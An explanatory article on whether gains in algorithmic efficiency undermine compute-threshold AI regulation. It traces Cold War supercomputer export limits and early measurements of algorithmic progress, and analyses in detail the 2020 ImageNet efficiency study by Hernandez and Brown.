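# Algorithmic efficiency gains as an early objection to compute-based AI governance

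## Compute thresholds and the objection from better algorithms

Compute-based governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power used to build and run it. Its best-known tool is the compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a developer must take steps such as notifying a government, testing the model or guarding it against theft, or may not train the model at all. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets one of 10²⁵. An early objection to such thresholds is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so the amount that lawmakers choose today will be enough to train a more capable model in a few years. How much this weakens a threshold depends on how fast training methods improve and what the threshold is for.

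### What a threshold counts

"Compute" can mean the chips and data centres on which AI runs, or the number of operations this hardware performs to train a particular model. Training thresholds are measured in the second sense. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training shows the model data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters through arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations in its training run.

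FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres. It can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly a thousand A100s a year. Real runs need more chips or more time because chips rarely work at their peak speed.

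There is no agreed standard for counting training compute. Developers first pre-train a model in a long run on a large body of data, then refine it with further, usually much smaller, rounds of training. The main disagreement is over whether to count these later rounds. Heim and Koessler would exclude them, while the EU's AI Act includes them.

### Why regulators chose it

Regulators care about what a model can do and what harm could follow, which compute indicates only indirectly. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its developers increase compute along with data and parameters, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Because these links are all loose, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They defend it as a first filter for choosing which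 models to examine more closely, with the developer's obligations then based on tests of the models themselves.

Training compute is a crude measure, but it is available earlier than better ones. A developer can estimate it from the planned design and the amount of data before the run begins, but can't test the model until it exists. Compute is also expensive, so a high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms. Assuming a low rental price, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

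Compute is also physical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw as much power as a town, that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and that a few companies dominate key steps of chip production. By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm once it has been published, and the US government's attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm failed. The objection is therefore awkward for regulators, because algorithmic progress, which they can hardly control, makes their control over compute less important.

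### Three trends that are easy to run together

A capability that one company has this year may be available to many a few years later, for any of three reasons. Algorithmic efficiency may have improved, meaning that newer methods reach the same performance with less training compute. Hardware price-performance may have improved, meaning that a dollar buys more operations; Heim and Koessler cite a doubling every 2.1 years for the processors used in machine learning. Or developers may be spending more. Over the years that Sastry and colleagues review, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, far faster than chips became cheaper, and they attribute the gap to investment in larger clusters.

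Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, which cheaper chips do not. Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP and costs $10 million to train. If chip prices halve, the next developer pays $5 million for the same 10²⁵ FLOP, so more developers can afford to train models that reach the EU's threshold. If algorithms become twice as efficient instead, the next developer also pays $5 million, but an equally capable model takes only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and falls below the threshold.

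If efficiency improves at a steady rate, the decline has a simple form:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If a capability first needs an amount of compute C₀, above a threshold T, and this requirement halves over each period h, it drops below T after h × log₂(C₀/T). This time depends heavily on h, and estimates of h differ widely. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed for one image-recognition task fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares a standard estimate for pre-training, about threefold a year, with its own range of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, which includes gains from later rounds of training.

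| Assumed rate | Halving time | Time to a 10-fold fall | Time to a 10,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44-fold in seven years | 16 months | 4.4 years | 18 years |
| 3-fold a year | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 60-fold a year | 2 months | 7 months | 2.3 years |

A tenfold fall would take a training run from the American threshold down to the European one. A 10,000-fold fall would bring a run of 10²⁶ FLOP down to about what a single A100 can do in a year at full speed. The table is arithmetic, not a forecast, because h may change over a decade and may differ between recognising images and writing software.

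Multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year gives *effective compute*. Two halving times after that year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁵. Hernandez and Brown asked how much compute the models of 2012 would have needed to match those of 2018 if they had been scaled up with more data and some tuning but no new ideas. The largest training runs grew 300,000-fold in those years and efficiency grew 25-fold, so they estimated that effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold. They label this part of their paper as more speculative than the rest.

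Some writers have proposed writing effective compute into the law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens this to adjusting prices for inflation. The threshold would be set at, say, 10²⁵ FLOP of 2023-level compute, and the number of actual operations it represents would fall as methods improved. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it for now. There is no agreement on which performance to hold constant. Effective compute also can't be measured until a model is finished, so regulators would lose the advantage of knowing in advance who is covered.

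### The objection and its two conclusions

Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. A rule uses training compute as a proxy for capability, and applies to models above a fixed amount.
2. The compute needed to reach any given capability falls over time.
3. Therefore models below the line come to have the capabilities that the rule's drafters wanted it to cover.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 describes how the rules work, though compute may also be becoming a weaker proxy for reasons other than efficiency gains. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* argues that pre-training compute was a reasonable guide when the EU drafted its Act but has become a worse one, because developers now rely more on synthetic data and extra training in reasoning, and the rules often miss the compute these use. That problem concerns which compute gets counted,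 while the efficiency objection would apply even if regulators counted every operation.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and the current dispute is over how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Whether developers can evade a threshold is a separate question. Heim and Koessler argue in defence of thresholds that a developer cannot simply cut compute to stay under one and keep the same model, since with today's methods less compute means a weaker model. This is a fair point, but it shows only that a threshold is hard to evade at any given time. Over time, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability for all developers, including those with no wish to avoid the rule.

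In *The Closing Window*, a paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI later on, Barnett (2026) states a weak and a strong conclusion that could follow for policy. The weak conclusion is that if developers can train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, the threshold has to come down. The strong conclusion is that compute eventually stops being a usable means of governing AI, for example if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

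The weak conclusion is hard to reject, but applying it is less automatic than it looks. A threshold would have to halve every h to keep up with a fixed capability. Heim and Koessler treat that pace as an upper limit, because a given capability may become less dangerous as society learns to cope with it. They also see a drawback in keeping that pace. Better algorithms put a given capability within reach of more actors, so a threshold that keeps falling covers start-ups and university groups, and the regulator has many more developers to oversee. Efficiency gains can therefore be used to argue for raising the threshold as well as for lowering it.

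The strong conclusion holds only if the compute needed for a given capability falls below the smallest amount that a government can monitor. Hardware progress matters here, even though it didn't affect the number of operations needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that better chips and better algorithms both reduce the hardware needed for a given capability, so monitoring has to cover smaller amounts of hardware. On the middle row of the table, the compute needed to match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 8.4 years to fall to what one chip can do in a year. If the number of operations available for the price of that chip also doubles every 2.1 years, this takes about six and a half years.

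Writers who take the strong conclusion seriously tend to state it conditionally. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that compute governance could become ineffective if algorithmic progress continues at its current pace, and Barnett's version also assumes that progress doesn't slow. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, concede that progress in hardware and software will erode many of its mechanisms. They argue that society should use the powerful compute it can still govern to build defences before dangerous capabilities reach hardware it can't govern. This means accepting the strong conclusion in the long run and treating a threshold as a way to gain time, so the halving time is the most important number.

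### Two things a threshold can be for

The threshold discussed so far stands for a level of capability. Its drafters estimate the minimum compute needed to train a model that can do some dangerous thing, and they want to cover every such model, whoever builds it. The objection from better algorithms undermines this use of a threshold. But a regulator may instead want to cover the few developers with the largest training runs, reasoning that unfamiliar dangers are most likely to appear in their models first. A threshold set for that purpose refers to a group that changes over time, and it can stay accurate even as the compute needed for any particular capability falls sharply.

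Sastry and colleagues distinguish between absolute and relative capabilities. The compute needed to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, falls each year, but the compute needed to match the best current model has risen. As long as larger training runs keep producing better models, a handful of developers will hold the most capable ones, and regulators can identify those developers by their compute. Better algorithms do not change this if everyone has them, because the developer with the most compute also benefits.

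A fixed threshold serves this second purpose badly, though mainly because spending on training keeps growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, against about 30 in April 2025. For a "frontier-connected" threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 models a year. No single number can track both the largest developers and a fixed capability for long, because the first requires a threshold that rises with the largest training runs and the second requires one that falls as the compute needed for that capability halves.

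Efficiency gains can still weaken a threshold tied to the frontier when the best methods are private. A developer with better algorithms than its rivals might then reach the frontier with a training run that falls below the threshold. There is evidence for this worry. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Within a day, backslashN (2026) wrote in a short post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the figure was bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute.

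## Computer export limits and early studies of algorithms, before 2018

Long before any government set a threshold for training AI, the United States used one to decide which computers its manufacturers could sell abroad. Fast computers help engineers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and find submarines, and during the Cold War the US and its allies tried to keep them out of communist countries. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study paid for by the Commerce Department, describe how this policy came to depend on a numerical threshold. The controls covered nearly every computer until the mid-1980s, when factories around the world began making millions of personal computers that nobody could track. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on machines such as the IBM PC-XT, and officials then had to define the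 boundary between ordinary computers and supercomputers.

The United States and Japan, the main producers of the fastest computers, at first limited exports informally. Under a 1984 agreement, they kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines and added new ones that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula behind this unit, called composite theoretical performance, accounted for several kinds of arithmetic and for how many digits the machine handled at once. It covered only hardware, because its designers deliberately left out software to keep the measure simple and applicable to any machine.

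MTOPS measure a computer's speed, as FLOP per second does, while the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the total computation in a training run. If one theoretical operation counts as one FLOP, a computer at 190,000 MTOPS, the highest limit the US ever set in this unit, would perform about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a year and need more than a million years to reach the EU's threshold.

### Why the limit kept rising

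Presidents revised the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in about eight years, doubling every ten months on average. The table combines figures from GAO, Goodman and colleagues, and McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a briefing for Congress.

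| Date of rule or announcement | Limit | Exports covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Supercomputers, under the agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | The same |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian users | Countries such as Russia, China and India |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS for military users, 12,300 for civilian users | The same countries |
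| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | The same countries, all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | The same |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit | The same |

The limit rose because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. By the early 1990s, the rules treated makers of office workstations as supercomputer companies. When President Clinton visited one of them, Silicon Graphics, in 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the firm's products exceeded it. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1991.

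The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete and recommended levels that would adjust as computing advanced. The subpanel also proposed loosening controls by default through a "sunset" rule, under which controls on a product would lapse after a set time unless a government agency objected. It suggested basing the period on price, with ten years for a machine costing $1 million or more and two years for one costing $4,000 or less.

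After reports that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress made the limit harder to raise. A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase by reporting on foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. The limit kept rising, and GAO found the justifications poor. The increase of January 2002 followed a letter from a computer industry coalition. The president's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early that year, and it named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was making them. Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen the level based on the market and what they thought they could control. Computers at or below that level could meet 98 percent of the US military's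 computing requirements.

So the power to adjust a threshold doesn't determine how anyone will use that power. The people who wanted a higher limit were well organised and could cite product launches, while the case for a lower limit depended on studies of military use that the government mostly had not done.

### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman and colleagues had tried to offer a better method. They argued that export limits made sense only if some problems very important to national security required fast computers, hostile countries had the skills to work on those problems, and the computers had features that made control possible. If all three conditions held, there should be a range of speeds within which a limit could do some good.

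The bottom of the range was the speed below which control no longer worked. To find it, they looked at how many units of a machine its makers sold, how small and cheap it was, whether dealers sold it, and how easily a buyer could add processors. They also looked at what Russia, China and India could build. They allowed up to two years after a product's launch for its market to mature, and put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

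The top of the range came from the military problems. The researchers asked people who worked on each problem for the smallest computer that would do the job, then looked up its rating. The answer often depended on how soon the result was needed, since a code broken a day late may be worthless. Research and development problems began to cluster at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A sensible limit would lie above the floor and below the problems that mattered. Its exact level depended on how cautious the government wanted to be and how many ordinary sales the limit would block. Because both ends of the range moved, the researchers wanted a review at least every twelve months.

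Computers too slow for any export limit to cover could already solve many well-known problems. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a rating of 958 MTOPS for the Cray computer on which engineers designed the F-22 fighter, far below the 1995 floor. Goodman and colleagues suspected that most military uses of fast computing were in the same position or would be by 2000. A 1998 follow-up from the same Stanford centre, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that controls were still workable but much weaker. It had become hard to find a problem that was important, within a hostile country's abilities, and dependent on computers that anyone could still control.

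The Clinton administration relied heavily on the 1995 study when it set the limits of January 1996, and the 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers fits the study's findings. But the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers was well under the supposed floor, and officials could not explain to auditors how they had arrived at it. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) also criticized the floor. The Stanford team had offered no empirical evidence that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and its tests were so vague that the number of units at which tracking became difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. GAO's own market survey found that countries such as Russia and China could not readily buy computers above even 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

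I think the evidence favored GAO's position, though the study had acknowledged that controllability is a matter of degree and depends on what a government will pay for it.

### A new unit in 2006

Raising the export threshold could not fix the flaws in MTOPS, the unit used to measure it. Cheap chips had gained circuits for the short, low-precision operations used in video and sound, and the MTOPS formula counted those operations. The Commerce Department's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006), the rule that retired MTOPS, stated that this overstated a machine's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The formula also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were better at some important military work.

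The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision floating-point operations. It multiplies a machine's peak speed by 0.9 if the machine has vector processors and by 0.3 otherwise, weights that the officials called a rough approximation of how the two types compare in practice. The new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second) allowed about 0.83 teraflops for a vector machine and 2.5 for any other. The level was again partly a concession to what others already had, since Chinese clusters of ordinary computers had appeared on the list of the world's 500 fastest.

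McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a 2001 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which argued that no single number can measure what a system of linked computers can do and that the export controls should be abolished. In 2003, the House of Representatives narrowly refused to repeal the legal requirements behind the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) was still revising the licence exception based on the 2006 unit four months after the October 2022 controls on advanced AI chips.

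### Better algorithms push the other way

This history is a seriously incomplete precedent for AI thresholds because the export limits used a unit that ignored software, so they could not reflect better algorithms. The limits went out of date because hardware became faster and more widely available, and each revision raised them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold meant to track capability, since the same capability then takes less compute.

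In 1995, Goodman and colleagues wrote that the minimum requirements for a problem of a given size "tend to drift downward", because improved algorithms, models and systems software get the same result with fewer computer cycles and less memory. This is an explicit statement of the second premise of the efficiency objection, though they were writing about weapons design and weather forecasting and did not estimate the rate. They also saw a tendency for requirements to rise, because engineers with faster machines take on larger problems and new uses keep appearing at the top of the range.

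Their method implies an unstated answer to the objection. If a problem's requirement falls but stays above the floor, the government can lower the limit to cover it. Once the requirement falls below the floor, lowering the limit achieves nothing, and they advised removing the problem from the list of reasons for controls. Better hardware brings that moment closer by raising the floor, as do better algorithms by lowering the requirement. Suppose a problem needs 10,000 MTOPS and the floor is 5,000 and doubles every two years. The floor reaches the requirement in two years if the requirement stays the same, and in one year if better algorithms halve the requirement every two years.

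### Early measurements of algorithmic progress

Some of the best records of how fast computing requirements fell came from mathematical optimisation. One branch, mixed-integer programming, searches for the best solution to a problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to assign to a route. Robert Bixby, who helped to create the commercial solver CPLEX, ran the versions released from 1991 to 2007 on the same hardware and a common set of problems. The software became more than 29,000 times faster, doubling in speed about every 13 months.

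Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covered logical satisfiability problems, chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation, and machine learning. Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. In chess, for example, programs had improved by about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and noisy estimates suggested that about half of this came from hardware.

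Both results probably overstate how fast algorithms in general improve. Grace pointed out that mixed-integer programming had attracted attention because it had improved so much, and that the physics simulations came from lists compiled to show off progress in software. Such selection can make a large difference. In regular competitions, satisfiability solvers improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year, while surveys that chose their problems afterwards found much faster progress. Bixby's figure has the further weakness that a solver's developers work hardest on the kinds of problem their customers bring them.

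There was even less evidence for AI. Grace's machine-learning data mostly tracked accuracy, which had risen by smaller and smaller steps, and a halving time for training compute can't be calculated from accuracy alone. But the study did show that algorithmic progress could be of the same order as hardware progress in quite different fields, which was enough to make a fixed limit on hardware look temporary.

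### Limiting hardware because of AI

By then, a few writers had proposed such limits because of AI itself. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas argued in the essay *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren* (2012) for restricting the production of more powerful processors. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy classed the idea among schemes for giving up the technology. They did not think such schemes were viable, because no general-purpose technology of this kind had ever been given up for good. The export limits are not a counterexample, since they kept fast computers from certain buyers but never stopped anyone from making them.

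That reply is about politics and would apply even if algorithms did not improve. It is unclear how far Berglas or the survey considered better algorithms. A cap on processors would face a harder version of the problem that a compute threshold faces, because every improvement in software would make the processors already sold more useful.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, did consider algorithms, and reached hardware regulation from the opposite direction, while arguing that fears of superintelligence were misplaced. The target was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves itself faster and faster. Bostrom's model sets the rate of improvement equal to the effort applied divided by the system's resistance to improvement:

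dI/dt = O/R

Here I is intelligence, O is effort and R is resistance. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall observed that if resistance also grows in proportion to intelligence, growth becomes linear and there is no explosion.

To see which case was more likely, Benthall treated prediction as a central part of intelligence and asked how a machine could get better at it by changing itself. It could improve its calculations until they were perfect and find faster algorithms until it reached the maximum speed of its hardware. It could not sensibly rewrite its starting assumptions without new evidence. That left better data and better hardware, both of which it would have to get from outside. Benthall suggested that regulators of computing hardware and data storage might therefore matter more to the future of AI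 than the people who design algorithms.

Benthall allows for better algorithms but gives no reason to think they are close to their limit. The computation a task requires can keep falling even if the hardware stays the same, as it did by a factor of thousands in Bixby's tests. Benthall was also writing about a single system improving itself, whereas a regulator has to account for everyone who publishes better methods.

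## The 2020 measurement on ImageNet

Grace and Bixby had measured algorithmic progress in older fields of computing, but for modern AI, researchers measured the growth in compute first. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Their chart runs from AlexNet, a neural network that classified photographs much better than earlier programs, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

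Amodei and Hernandez counted operations in two ways. If a paper described its network in enough detail, they multiplied the operations needed for one training example by the number of examples. Otherwise they took the number of chips and the days of training, and assumed that the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, the first method gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the second 5 × 10¹⁷. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with the 300,000-fold increase in the trend.

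They named algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of progress, and called the first two "difficult to track". Counting operations doesn't capture improvements in what each operation achieves. If training methods had also improved, the largest runs of 2018 were further ahead of AlexNet than the 300,000-fold figure suggested, and anyone could match AlexNet with less compute. Once compute was well measured, Hernandez looked for the best measure of the other two drivers, as recalled in the interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). That search led to the paper on algorithmic efficiency that Hernandez wrote with Tom Brown, a colleague at OpenAI.

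### Fixing the score and counting the cost

Machine-learning researchers usually report a better score but give little information about the compute used to reach it. Such scores are hard to turn into a rate of progress, partly because equal gains are not equally difficult. Going from 94.99 to 99.99 percent accuracy, for example, is much more impressive than going from 89 to 94. Computer scientists avoid this problem when they compare sorting methods, because every method produces the same sorted list and only the amount of computation differs. Hernandez and Brown did the same for neural networks by choosing one score and measuring how much compute each network needed to reach it.

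The task was to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A network gives five labels for each photograph, and its top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which one of the five is correct. The target was 79.1 percent, the accuracy of a standard open-source version of AlexNet. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0 percent, but Hernandez and Brown scored a single central crop of each photograph, which not all of the older papers did.

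They then took more than a dozen later networks, mostly from public re-implementations, and trained them from scratch on the same photographs. They made few changes to the recommended settings. For each network they noted when it first matched AlexNet, and calculated the compute used up to that point:

training compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here holds 1.28 million images. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, or 8.9 × 10¹⁶ operations. The total in the paper's appendix is three times as large, 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, evidently because training also works backwards through the network to adjust its parameters. The 2018 analysis used the same factor of three, but its figure was nearly twice as high, probably because that analysis counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations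 instead of one. The difference cancels out when one network's total is divided by another's.

By 2019, the network requiring the least compute was EfficientNet-b0, which needed only 4 epochs at 0.39 billion operations per image. Its training took 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in total, 44 times less than AlexNet's.

The table lists each network that set an efficiency record. The dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of such records.

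| Network | Date | Epochs | Billion operations per image | Saving in epochs | Saving per epoch | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
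| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Training a network takes less compute if the network learns more from each image, and so needs fewer epochs, or if it does less arithmetic per image. GoogLeNet did more than twice as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, so its saving per epoch is below 1, but it learned so much faster that its training took 4.3 times less compute overall. Compared with AlexNet, ShuffleNet v2 saved 4.5-fold on epochs and 5.5-fold on arithmetic per image, which multiply to a 25-fold saving. EfficientNet-b0 did more arithmetic per image than ShuffleNet v2 but needed only a fifth as many epochs. Its savings over AlexNet were 22-fold on epochs and 2.0-fold on arithmetic per image, or 44-fold in total.

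These are the best networks, and a typical new network did much worse. Two that Hernandez and Brown tested, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, although VGG-11 could reach a higher final accuracy. ResNet-50 needed a little under half as much as AlexNet. A regulator who wants to know the least compute that could produce a given capability is right to follow the record, but the record is a poor guide to how fast ordinary practice improves.

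Hernandez and Brown compared the 44-fold saving with Moore's law, which they took to mean that the cost of an operation halves every two years. At that rate, the same training run would have become 11 times cheaper over the seven years. The comparison depends on the doubling time assumed. The 2018 analysis originally assumed 18 months, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, and OpenAI later changed this to two years. At the faster rate, hardware would have gained about 25-fold in seven years, and the algorithmic gain would still be larger, but by less than a factor of two.

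### Where the savings came from

Hernandez and Brown attributed the efficiency gain to five improvements. They ran a few experiments that each removed or changed one feature, but relied mainly on what each network's designers had reported. They noted that designers have an incentive to emphasise whatever is new.

One idea behind the gains was sparsity, which means leaving out many of the connections in a network so that there is less to calculate. GoogLeNet's designers named sparsity as their main inspiration, and ShuffleNet's designers largely credited replacing a dense type of layer with a sparser one. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought it reasonable to credit sparsity with at least the 4.3-fold gain that came with GoogLeNet. On that assumption, a factor of about 5.8 in ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain remains for two other ideas.

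The first of those is batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers to keep them within a steady range. Its inventors reported matching the accuracy of an earlier network with 14 times fewer operations. Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without it, and the network failed to learn at all, though they suspected that more careful starting values would have helped. The second is the residual connection, a shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output. Both ShuffleNet and EfficientNet use it, but Hernandez and Brown give no separate figure for how much computation it saves.

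Networks can also be the wrong size for the accuracy required. Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy, which cut the compute needed to reach that accuracy by a factor of 2.1.

The last gain came from automating the design. Tan and Le's *EfficientNet* (2019) describes a computer search for a network with high accuracy and few operations, which found EfficientNet-b0. Tan and Le then enlarged this network by a fixed rule for its depth, width and image resolution. They worked out the rule on the small network because repeating the search on larger ones would have taken too much computation. Hernandez and Brown estimated that EfficientNet was 1.8 times as efficient as ShuffleNet.

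The 44-fold figure counts only the final training run, not the compute used in such a search, which can be very large. Amodei and Hernandez estimated that an earlier search, which trained 12,800 networks, used about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than 100,000 times what EfficientNet-b0 needs to match AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0 came from a different search, and anyone can reuse a good design once it has been found. But the developer who first achieves an efficiency gain may use far more compute than the final run alone, and rules that count only that run would miss the rest.

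### Sixteen months

The dates in OpenAI's list support the published doubling time of 16 months. AlexNet is dated 1 June 2012 and EfficientNet 28 May 2019, so the period is seven years. A 44-fold gain is about 5.46 doublings, which over 84 months gives one doubling every 15.4 months. A line fitted through all six records gives 15.8 months. Hernandez and Brown describe the period as seven years in most of the paper, but as six years in their table comparing different tasks. The six years look like a slip, and would have given a doubling time of only 13 months.

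The measured rate of improvement is an average over uneven steps. Efficiency rose from 11 to 21 times AlexNet's in eleven weeks of 2017, after rising only from 4.3 to 11 times in the previous two and a half years. Because there were only six records in all, a regulator who reviewed a threshold every year or two could easily have seen either no progress or a sudden jump between reviews.

Training AlexNet took 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, tens of millions of times less than the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. The ImageNet experiment does not show that methods improve at the same rate for training runs of that size.

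### Other tasks

Hernandez and Brown repeated the comparison at a higher accuracy to see whether the rate was peculiar to AlexNet's level. ResNet-50 reaches 92.9 percent top-5 accuracy, and about four years later an EfficientNet matched it with a tenth of the compute. Hernandez and Brown reported a doubling time of 17 months and were surprised at how close it was to the 16 months at AlexNet's level.

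This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figures for ResNet-50 are inconsistent. A tenfold gain in four years is a doubling every 14 months. But OpenAI lists the compute of the two networks as 17 and 0.75 units, a 23-fold gain, which would mean a doubling about every 11 months. The faster figures still support the claim that efficiency improved at both levels, but they do not show that it improved at the same rate.

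Outside image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found faster gains over shorter periods:

| Task | Older and newer system | Saving | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation, higher score | GNMT, Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
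| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five, its rerun | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

The translation result is the most relevant to later AI because today's language models are built on the Transformer. Training Seq2Seq took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The smaller version of the Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for its full training run and matched Seq2Seq about 20 percent of the way through, so the ratio is 4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸), or about 61.

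Some of that gain reflects how the older system was built. OpenAI's list labels it an ensemble, a group of networks whose answers are combined, and its compute is exactly five times one of Amodei and Hernandez's two estimates for a single Seq2Seq network. So one Transformer apparently replaced five networks. This saves compute for anyone who needs the ensemble's score, but the individual networks improved by less than 61-fold.

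The two results on games are even weaker evidence of a long-run rate. Each came from a single research group improving its own recent system, and Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing them with the rates for images and translation. Dota 2's makers changed the game about every two weeks during the original ten months of training, so some of that training went to adapting to new rules, while the rerun needed to learn only the final version.

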